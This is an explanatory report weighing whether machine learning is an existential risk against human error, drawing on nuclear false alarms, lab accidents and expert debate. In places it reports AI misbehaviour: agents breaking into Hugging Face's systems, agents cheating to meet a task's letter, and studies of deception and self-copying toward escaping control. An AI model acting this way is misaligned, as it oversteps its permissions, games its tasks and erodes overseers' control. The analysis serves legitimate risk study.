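# Has machine learning become an existential risk, and will human error be the greater danger in the coming decades?

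## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or another disaster from which humanity never recovers. Many people think that machine learning, the technique behind today's AI, is far too weak to do this, and that human carelessness and bad judgement will be the main danger for decades. Many AI safety researchers reply that AI is improving too fast for its present limits to be reassuring. In 2026, the careers charity 80,000 Hours argued in *'Warning shots' for AI* that losing control of powerful AI systems could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years.

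The sceptical view runs together three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Current AI cannot cause an existential catastrophe.
2. AI will not be able to cause one for decades.
3. Over those decades, human error will cause more of the danger than machine capability will.

Suppose that no AI system in 2026 could end humanity, but that in 2032 a developer trains one that could design a virus capable of it. The claim about today is then true and the claim about the coming decades is false. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the developer guards the system well enough that it adds a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year, while the yearly chance of a civilisation-ending war starting from a misread radar alarm is one in 1,000. Human error is then still the greater danger, even though AI has gained the ability to end humanity. If the two probabilities were swapped, AI would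 be the greater danger.

Anyone who believes it will be decades before AI can destroy civilisation must also believe that it can't do so now. If "danger" means existential danger, they also have most of the case for human error as the greater danger. That no longer follows if lesser catastrophes count, because AI too weak to destroy civilisation might still do more damage over thirty years than human error does. The comparison therefore depends a good deal on how bad an outcome has to be before it counts.

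### What makes a risk existential

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom originally defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This definition depends more on whether the harm is permanent than on how many people die. Bostrom gives the example of a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, which would be horrible but endurable because humanity could eventually recover. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future people would be locked into: a world without humans, a world whose civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery, or a dystopia in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that nobody can change.

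Some philosophers prefer a narrower reading. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) propose that "existential risk" in the AI debate should mean primarily the risk of extinction, since that is what most participants discuss. They also found that writers on both sides switched between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" without saying whether they meant different things.

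The narrow reading is clearer, but it makes it easier for the sceptic to defend the claim that AI cannot cause an existential catastrophe. A government that used AI surveillance to make its rule permanent could be a counterexample on Ord's reading, but not on the narrow one, because it would not have caused extinction. This report uses the broad sense because it is the usual one in philosophy and the harder test for the sceptic. An existential risk is therefore a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

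### From a model to a catastrophe

In machine learning, developers produce a model by writing a program that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs match a body of examples or score well on a set of tasks. Developers don't write the model's rules themselves, as programmers do in ordinary software, so they can discover afterwards that it has learned something other than what they meant to teach.

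A chatbot is a model inside a larger AI system, which also includes parts such as a user interface and filters for harmful content. An AI agent is a model that takes many steps towards a goal by itself, using tools such as code and websites. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also includes delegating tasks to other agents in its definition, and specifies "little to no human oversight". These distinctions matter for the argument that a system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, which one might call the inability argument. A model that can do little harm through a chat window may be able to do much more as an agent with a network connection. People can also remove the filters, because they are part of the system around the model.

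There are three broad routes from such systems to catastrophe: accident, misuse and loss of control.

In an accident, people use AI for a legitimate purpose and it causes harm that nobody intended. This can happen without any part breaking. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from safety engineering and stresses that each AI in a larger system can operate exactly as its developers trained it while the system as a whole drifts into a hazardous state.

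Misuse is harm that people do with AI on purpose. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers showed that an AI system meant for discovering medicines could easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known agent.

Loss of control is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. This definition is close to the wording of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. Barrett and colleagues quote a stricter definition from the International AI Safety Report, under which systems must be outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". An agent that engineers took a weekend to stop might meet the panel's definition but not the report's. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, likewise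 separates loss of control from single acts of disobedience in a laboratory.

Loss of control can be passive or active. In passive loss of control, the machine offers no resistance, but people hand over more and more decisions, because competitors are doing so or because they trust the results, until nobody can oversee those decisions in practice. In active loss of control, the system gets around human oversight or opposes it. Passive loss looks a lot like a human failure involving a machine, which is one reason the sceptic's contrast between human error and machine capability is harder to draw than it sounds.

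Sources sort the routes differently. Swoboda and colleagues sort them by whether the system pursues goals against human interests, so they group accident and misuse together and treat AI with misaligned goals separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts them by whether somebody meant harm, so it puts loss of control with ordinary reliability problems under "malfunctions" and gives malicious use its own heading.

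Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist and co-chair of the UN panel, named three conditions for loss of control in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN press release for the panel's first brief. The AI system must have a misaligned goal, meaning one that differs from what its developers or users intended. It must also be able to pursue that goal, and it must be in an environment that allows it to, such as one with open network access and little monitoring.

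The outcome requires all three conditions, so removing any one of them prevents it. A misaligned system behind strong enough safeguards stays under control, and so does a powerful system with the right goals. The inability argument concerns only capability. People largely determine the other two conditions, because they choose the training methods and decide what a system is allowed to access. A real loss of control will therefore tend to have both human and machine causes, and an investigator who looks for either kind will probably find it.

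### Kinds of human error

The psychologist James Reason's chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* sorts errors by what the person intended. Slips and lapses are failures to carry out a sound plan, and mistakes are failures of the plan itself. Violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule, form a separate class. The last column of the table applies the scheme to AI with invented cases.

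| Kind | What goes wrong | A real or typical case | What it might be in AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The person means to do the right thing and does another | A physician writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 | An engineer gives an agent access to the wrong server |
| Lapse | Memory fails | A nurse gives a dose late | A team forgets to turn monitoring back on after maintenance |
| Mistake | The action goes to plan, but the plan is wrong | A physician adjusts a dose with the wrong formula | A manager relies on last year's tests to judge this year's model |
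| Violation | The person knowingly breaks a rule | Operators at Chernobyl switched off successive safety systems | A researcher skips a required review to meet a release date |

Reason further divides mistakes into two kinds. Rule-based mistakes come from misapplying a good rule, applying a bad one or failing to apply a good one. Knowledge-based mistakes come from improvising where no rules exist yet, and Reason considers errors certain in such situations. People who build and test the newest AI systems spend much of their time in these situations.

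Violations are close to misuse. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes them as intentional but usually well-meaning, since people cut corners to get the job done and only rarely to do damage. HSE uses "error" only for unintended actions and groups both errors and violations under "human failure". In the AI dispute, "human error" usually has a wider meaning, and it can reasonably include violations as long as nobody wanted the harm. An act meant to cause harm is misuse. The popular argument from human frailty, that AI is dangerous only through human failings, blurs this line because it includes malice among those failings.

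An organisation can also fail in ways that no single worker does. In 1988 three trains collided at Clapham Junction in London, killing 35 people. The immediate cause was an old wire that a technician had left in place while rewiring a signal box. Reason classes this as a rule-based mistake, because the man habitually bent old wires back instead of removing them. But HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999) lists contributory causes that were mostly failings of the railway: poor supervision, problems with training and testing, lessons not learnt from earlier incidents, and no effective system for limiting working hours.

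Reason (2000), in *Human error*, calls an act like the technician's an active failure and the background weaknesses latent conditions. He compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes open, close and move. An accident happens only when the holes in many slices line up. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers, managers and the people who write procedures, and Reason adds that such decisions "may be mistaken, but they need not be". An organisation can therefore build up a dangerous weakness through choices that were each defensible at the time, and "error" may not be the right word for those choices.

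### What would count as evidence

The claim that current AI cannot cause an existential catastrophe gains support when testers try hard to draw out a dangerous ability, with safeguards off and good tools available, and fail. It would lose most of its support if somebody demonstrated every step of some route to catastrophe under realistic conditions, but demonstrating only one step would prove little.

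Existing tests are not good enough to settle the matter either way. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that would help a system escape control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself to other machines. They asked whether each study measured what it was supposed to measure, covered the whole property, and produced results that would carry over to real use. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. No study met their bar for a firmer judgement that a dangerous property was present, a result sceptics can fairly cite. However, the grade was low mainly because the tests were artificial, not because the systems had passed them safely. The systems also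 dated from mid-2025 or earlier, a generation behind the newest ones when the paper came out. Uuk and colleagues suspect that no responsible experiment could test the most dangerous abilities realistically enough, so the claim that machine learning is already an existential risk may never be cleanly confirmed.

Incidents outside the laboratory are more realistic, but so far they have been much smaller than an existential catastrophe. According to the UN panel, all three conditions for loss of control were present when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. That incident is better evidence about control than about whether AI could end civilisation.

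The claim that AI will stay harmless for decades is a forecast, so no test of a current system can establish it. Flattening progress would support it, as would an obstacle that money and effort cannot quickly remove. Sustained rapid progress counts against it. In July 2026, Olivia Le Poidevin of Reuters reported the UN panel's finding that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months. Over five years, complexity would grow about 380-fold at the slower rate and more than 30,000-fold at the faster one. Trends do break, and a system that can finish a long task cannot necessarily cause a catastrophe. Still, anyone who expects AI to stay harmless for decades has to explain what will stop or slow this trend.

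The claim about human error is the hardest to test, because counting causes does not help. HSE estimates that up to 80% of accidents are attributable at least in part to what people did or failed to do, but those accidents can also have almost any other cause. If every decision to build or use a machine counts as a human failing once it turns out badly, then human error causes all technological harm by definition. Swoboda and colleagues point out that this makes the claim trivial.

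A better approach is to vary one cause and hold the other fixed. If the same blunder would have done as much harm with a much weaker system, or with no AI at all, the harm should be attributed to human error. If people behaved as they always had and the harm grew because the system was more capable, the increase should be attributed to capability. Many cases will be mixed. Reason observes that the outcome of an error depends mostly on its surroundings: flipping the wrong switch in a kitchen is mildly embarrassing, but at Chernobyl a wrongly handled control was a necessary part of the disaster. More capable AI could likewise make a common slip serious. The case for human error as the greater danger would be stronger if investigations repeatedly showed that people had neglected ordinary precautions that would have worked. The strongest evidence against it would be a finding that staff had followed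 good practice and the system had still overcome their safeguards.

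## Human error as a source of catastrophe before machine learning

The case for human error as the greater danger rests largely on the Cold War. A 2016 article in The Conversation imagined an AI in charge of the US nuclear arsenal that mistakes a reactor meltdown for a Soviet attack and fires its missiles. The article compared this to the deadly mistakes that people "almost made during the Cold War" and blamed human incompetence, not an evil machine. Historians now know a good deal about those mistakes, partly because the US government has declassified many of its files. The history only partly supports the argument, because in the three best-known false alarms, computers wrongly indicated an attack and people correctly disbelieved them.

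### Three nuclear false alarms

In the late 1970s the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command in Colorado, gathered data from satellites that detected the heat of rocket engines and from radars that tracked missiles. NORAD's computers turned the data into warnings for the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

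On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centers showed a massive Soviet attack. Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) gives the popular explanation, that a technician mistakenly put a training tape into a NORAD computer. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's annotated collection of declassified documents, calls the tape story a distortion. NORAD had been testing software on its live warning computers, and a simulated attack somehow passed into the regular display. Smith's later military account, *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, says the testers ran the test on the operational system instead of the offline backup it called for. Investigators never settled the cause. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the head of the Air Force that four months of work had failed to reproduce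 the fault, and left open whether human error, computer error or both had caused it.

The armed forces reacted at once. At least ten fighters took off, bomber crews went to their planes, and the president's airborne command post left without the president. NORAD was confident after eight minutes that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Officers had checked with the radar sites, which had detected no missiles, and some people had doubted the warning from the start because relations with Moscow were calm. The clearest human failing came before the test, when NORAD's staff asked for a separate computer for testing and did not get one, for "lack of funds". The military later spent $16 million on a separate test centre, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors.

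A faulty 46-cent chip caused the alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD continually sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, and the chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), reconstructs what followed. At about 2:26 a.m. SAC's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later more appeared. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, where nobody had any sign of a launch, but SAC's duty controller still ordered the bomber crews to start their engines. The screens cleared and then showed land-based missiles on their way. Within minutes the officers had concluded that the data were false, because the satellites and radars had detected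 nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts had received different numbers.

Computer chips sometimes fail, and the system's designers could have planned for it. Instead, they used the same format for routine test messages as for attack warnings, and NORAD had no screen that showed what it was sending out. On 6 June, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, with the other command posts still connected. The fault recurred, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

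In the most famous incident from these alarms, probably on 3 June 1980, a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning the president when the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980. June seems more likely because the hour matches that alarm and a chip putting twos in place of zeros would produce a number like 2,200.

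Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the country close to nuclear war. Their figures partly support this. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences to evaluate signals that might have meant a threat to North America. Only four alarms in that time led to the next stage, which brings in senior commanders, and none led to the last, which brings in the president. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured. He argued, according to the National Security Archive's summary, that officers might have reacted more dangerously if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Such a coincidence was plausible, since in March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, Soviet forces fired four missiles in training and one appeared to threaten the United States.

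Soviet officers faced their own false alarm on 26 September 1983, at a much tenser time, three weeks after a Soviet jet had shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker near Moscow that received data from the new Soviet warning satellites. The system signalled one US missile launch, then four more, and gave the alert its highest reliability rating. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out a likely cause. The satellite viewed the US missile fields at a shallow angle, which normally kept out stray sunlight. But near the autumn equinox, the sun lined up with the satellite and a missile base in Montana. High clouds probably then reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors, where it resembled the hot exhaust of a missile.

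Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles, and radar operators told him they had registered nothing. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50, but he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. They later reprimanded him, officially for mistakes in his logbook. According to Forden and colleagues, Petrov believed that the investigators wanted to blame human error to avoid admitting that the military had rushed flawed equipment into service.

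Petrov probably did not save the world single-handedly. Writing on his research site, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, in 2022, Pavel Podvig pointed out that the alarm went up the chain of command automatically and that at least three higher layers would have assessed it. He also argued that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning alone, and that its forces would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil even if every layer had believed the alarm. His emphasis had changed since 2000, when an article he co-wrote called the incident "all but disastrous". If he is right about Soviet launch plans, 1983 was a less narrow escape than is commonly believed, although he concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

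Petrov thought the lesson was about human error. "A person can always make a mistake," he said in an interview that Shuster recounted in *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War* (2017). The three alarms only partly support his view. People made the decisions that let false data onto the screens, such as testing software on a live system. But if the same computers had been able to launch missiles by themselves, those decisions could have started a war. Human judgement, together with a second set of sensors to check against, prevented one.

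### Accidents with pathogens

Laboratory accidents are better evidence for the human-error claim, because in most of them there is no misleading computer output and no one in a position to catch the mistake.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, gave the best-known explanation in the memoir *Biohazard* (1999). By this account, workers had removed a clogged air filter, the supervisor forgot to note this in the logbook, and the next shift started the machinery without a filter. Alibek heard this second-hand, so the details are uncertain, though the release is not in doubt. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. In 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind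 of the laboratory. At least 66 people died. The outbreak stayed local mainly because anthrax rarely spreads from person to person.

The 1977 influenza outbreak is more relevant to existential risk because influenza spreads from person to person. An H1N1 virus appeared in China and the Soviet Union that year and spread around the world, mostly infecting people under about 26. Its genes closely matched those of strains from around 1950, although a virus circulating in people normally changes a great deal in that time. Most researchers infer that it had been stored in a freezer, but they dispute how it got out. A laboratory worker may have caught it, or scientists may have given people a badly weakened live virus in a vaccine trial. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall, who reviewed the evidence in 2015, thought the vaccine trial more likely. Both would be human errors, but better containment would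 have prevented only the laboratory leak. Nobody stopped the virus, but it was fairly mild and many older people were already immune.

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists both outbreaks among 71 incidents and puts the deaths at Sverdlovsk above 100. It covers only pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards. The most common type of publicly known incident is an accidental exposure or infection during research, such as the needle injury that killed a Russian worker with Ebola in 2004. In 2004 and 2005, about 6,500 laboratories worldwide received samples of H2N2 influenza, a type that had caused a pandemic in 1957, as part of a diagnostic test. No infections followed. The 71 incidents also include deliberate attacks, such as the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001, so not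 all of them were human errors. The true number of dangerous incidents is surely higher than 71, because an earlier review of the medical literature had found only three of these incidents, and workers who report accidents may be blamed and their laboratories may lose money.

Klotz (2019), in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs*, has better data on causes. US laboratories reported 749 incidents to a federal safety programme between 2009 and 2015, and Klotz attributes 594 of them (79.3%) to human error. The share was 67.2% in a separate set of 128 incidents. Some serious errors went unnoticed for years. For example, a US Defense Department laboratory sent live anthrax to almost 200 other laboratories over 12 years because its staff believed they had killed the bacteria. But Klotz also counts needle injuries and spills as human error, while suggesting that blunt plastic needles and laboratory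 carts would prevent some of them. Those incidents could equally be attributed to the equipment.

### Normal accidents and the trouble with blame

The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory around this difficulty in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that nobody has time to intervene. In a system with both properties, small failures that would be harmless alone will eventually combine into a large one. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how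 the system works, not because they happen often. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds complexity.

At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room indicator suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. This can be called operator error, although their conclusion was reasonable given the misleading instrument.

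The June 1980 alarms fit Perrow's theory quite well. A fault in the equipment that sent test messages looked like a missile attack, and SAC's officers had orders to alert the bomber crews on any sign of one. The search for the fault then set off a second alarm. Afterwards SAC loosened the coupling by telling its officers, under most conditions, to check NORAD's warnings against data directly from the sensors before acting, but GAO found in 1985 that false events had not stopped. Perrow's critics reply that some organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews, run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with few serious accidents. The dispute is hard to settle because a long run without a disaster can come from good management or luck.

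Some safety researchers, notably Sidney Dekker, treat human error as a symptom of trouble elsewhere in a system, not as an explanation. This is often right about operators. The duty officers in 1979, 1980 and 1983 could not have kept the false data off their screens by being more careful. GAO traced NORAD's computer problems mainly to poor planning and management, and to an attempt to make the command's needs fit a particular type of computer. Mistakes by planners and managers are human errors too, but an engineer who wants to prevent the next accident needs to know whether to retrain the operator, redesign the equipment or replace the manager, and the term "human error" doesn't distinguish between them.

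### The yearly odds of accidental nuclear war

An inadvertent nuclear war starts when a country mistakes a false alarm for a real attack and strikes back. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the likelihood of such a war by combining the rate of false alarms with the probability that leaders would launch missiles in response. Its central estimate is about 1% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. The range is so wide largely because nobody has data on how often leaders who believed a false alarm would launch, although false alarms themselves have been common enough to count.

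Later work has not narrowed the range much. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) collected 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but did not estimate an overall probability. In 2019 Luisa Rodriguez of the research group Rethink Priorities combined historical evidence, expert opinion and forecasts to estimate the chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia, including deliberate war, at roughly 0.4% a year.

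Small yearly risks add up. If the probability of war in a given year is *p*, the probability of getting through that year without one is 1 − *p*. If *p* stays the same and each year is independent of the others, the probability of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of at least one war in *n* years is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Probability of war each year | Probability of at least one war in 30 years |
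|---|---|
| 0.02% (bottom of the 2013 range) | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.4% (Rodriguez) | 11% |
| 1% (2013 central estimate) | 26% |
| 7% (top of the 2013 range) | 89% |

The risk varies from year to year, since a false alarm is more dangerous during a crisis, but the formula shows how much depends on *p*. The same formula applies to laboratories. Klotz cites an estimate of a 20% chance that at least one of ten laboratories working on airborne bird flu would release it within ten years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Klotz puts the chance that a release would start a pandemic at perhaps 15%, so the chance of a pandemic from these laboratories is about 3% a decade. This figure is rough, and Klotz opposes most such research, but a second set of incident reports pointed to a much higher rate of release.

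None of these numbers is a probability of extinction. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay for the Washington think tank CSIS, James Lewis calls nuclear weapons the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe, and says smaller arsenals have reduced the risk. But the war he describes, with hundreds of millions dead and entire economies destroyed, would leave most of humanity alive. Famine could kill far more people. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that smoke from a war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion. Even then some people would survive, and they might or might not rebuild. If 5% of such wars (an invented figure) led to a collapse from which civilisation never recovered, a 26% chance of war over 30 years would mean a 1.3% chance of existential catastrophe.

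No accidental nuclear war has happened, which counts against the highest estimates of *p*. At 7% a year, the chance of getting through 40 years without such a war is under 6%. At 1% a year it is 67%, so 40 years without one are only weak evidence that *p* is lower than 1%.

Survivors may also underestimate the danger. Suppose a thousand planets like Earth each face a 1% yearly risk of a war that kills everyone. After 40 years, about 670 still have inhabitants, and their historians find no such war in their records. They would be wrong to conclude that the risk had been close to zero. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Philosophers disagree about how far to correct for it, and it applies only partly to nuclear war, which would probably leave many people alive to record it. Secrecy also leads people to underestimate the danger.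 Petrov kept quiet for ten years, and the public did not learn of another US false alarm, from May 1980, until the National Security Archive published the files in 2012.

### Early warnings about machines

While governments were building the first of these warning systems, a few mathematicians were already worrying about machines far more capable than the ones at NORAD. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, warned in 1960 that a machine may act so fast that people notice a mistake too late to intervene. They had therefore "better be quite sure" that the purpose they give it is the one they want. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing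 on wartime codebreaking, argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

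## From "decades away" to the extinction statement, 2012 to 2023

For almost fifty years after Good's article, computers were so limited that few AI researchers thought much about losing control of them. The field changed in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep neural network, a model with many layers of parameters, in an annual contest for recognising objects in photographs. Their network's five best guesses missed the right label for about 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Companies soon built similar networks for speech, translation and games.

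In 2014 Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing a badly chosen goal. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates expressed similar fears. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) objected that none of the three was an AI researcher, and collected the views of unworried specialists. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* answered with a list of professors and industry scientists who took the danger seriously. They were a minority, and even most of them thought the danger was a long way off.

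### Why the danger looked remote

Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known argument for not worrying. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared work on preventing evil AI to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars", a problem that people might have to deal with in hundreds of years but can do nothing useful about now. As technical evidence, he said that translation systems like Baidu's had been trained on nearly every text that existed in both English and Chinese, yet translated far worse than people who had read a tiny fraction as much. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and he was more worried about jobs.

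The Mars comparison holds only if people can safely wait until the problem is close. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already disputed this. Its two writers expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but thought making it safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination. If so, work on a problem several decades away should start immediately.

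*Rise of Concerns About AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) took a more moderate position. Thomas Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, and Eric Horvitz was a former president. They thought the risk of losing control of AI was very small and far in the future, but they wanted scientists to study it. They also thought an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described seemed to conflict with what computer scientists knew about the limits of learning and reasoning algorithms.

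Dietterich and Horvitz were more concerned about five nearer risks: programming errors, cyberattacks, instructions that a machine follows too literally, confusion when control passes between a person and a machine, and damage to jobs and incomes. Three of the five are largely human errors, so their argument was an early and careful version of the claim that human error is the greater danger. But they also warned that an autonomous system in charge of weapons or financial markets "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks".

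Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued that the popular fear confused intelligence with autonomy. A program can be very good at solving problems without having goals of its own, and that was a fair description of AI in 2015. The distinction is less reassuring once companies build agents, because the developers then supply the autonomy.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, attributed the fears to errors of prediction in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). He argued that people overestimate new technologies in the short run, treat imagined machines as magic with no limits, and forget how slowly industry replaces its equipment. When a program labels a photograph, they assume it understands the scene as a person who could label it would. They are misled by words such as "learning", which mean something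 much narrower for machines. They also imagine superintelligence arriving in an otherwise unchanged world, but Brooks expected people to have years of experience with weaker, merely annoying machines first.

The remaining error was assuming that exponential growth would continue. The iPod's storage doubled roughly every year up to 2007, and Brooks had once used that trend to impress research sponsors. If it had continued, a $400 iPod would have had 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, when the best iPhone had 256. The growth stopped because customers already had room for all their music.

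Some of Brooks's claims are easy to check because he publishes dated predictions and scores them. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he noted that he had correctly expected a major new AI technique to emerge between 2023 and 2027, but had not foreseen that it would be the large language model, which learns to predict text. A later update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, covers the first half of 2026. The table lists the main abilities that the sceptics thought AI lacked.

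| Ability missing in 2015–2018 | Who pointed it out | Where it stands in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence, as opposed to separate skills | Dietterich and Horvitz | One model can write software, prove theorems and discuss a contract, although its abilities are still uneven. |
| Working out what people mean by an instruction | Dietterich and Horvitz | Models usually manage this in conversation, but agents still sometimes cheat to meet the letter of a task. |
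| Coping with surprises | Dietterich and Horvitz | Performance is patchy: in a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, driverless taxis passed 7,000 dark traffic lights but asked for human help so often that they blocked junctions. |
| Learning from as few examples as people need | Ng | Training still takes far more text than anyone could read, though a trained model can pick up many new tasks from a few examples. |
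| Answering simple questions about a photo of a Frisbee game | Brooks | Ordinary chatbots do this easily. |
| Adapting when the rules of a game change | Brooks | A language model can read a new rule and apply it, while a specialised game program generally needs retraining. |
| Entering a new field without custom engineering | Brooks | Models do this routinely in fields that people can describe in text or code. |
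| A lasting memory and an ongoing existence | Brooks | Agents can keep notes and work for long periods. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that language models still needed some form of memory for past events, and probably continuous updating, and that work on both had some way to go. |
| Getting around a cluttered home with steps | Brooks | Brooks knew of no laboratory demonstration by mid-2026. |

Most of the abilities that involve language and images arrived within a decade, but most of those that need a body did not. Brooks therefore forecast robotics well and software less well. Software matters more for existential risk, because a system that can write programs, send messages and pay people can do damage without a body.

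### A survey about timing

Etzioni tried to settle what experts thought by asking them. In March 2016 the AAAI sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it had honoured for long and significant contributions. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows replied, or 41%. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results:

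| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded in *MIT Technology Review* that the experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that he had not asked the survey's respondents about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. They pointed out that Bostrom did not expect superintelligence soon either, and that nobody dismisses climate change because its worst effects are decades away. They also recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called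 the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers about outcomes. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". This is better evidence about danger than Etzioni's question produced, but the 15% combines both categories, so a respondent could reach it by expecting mass unemployment. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues began larger surveys of both timing and outcomes.

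Dafoe and Russell were right that a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive cannot show that it will be safe. But Etzioni's survey is still relevant to the claim that AI will stay harmless for decades. None of the fellows expected superintelligence by March 2026, and it had not arrived by then. Nobody can confirm the forecast of "more than 25 years" until 2041. The survey's high threshold for superintelligence weakens it as evidence for the sceptic, because an AI system could help to cause a catastrophe long before it surpassed the best human brains in practically every field.

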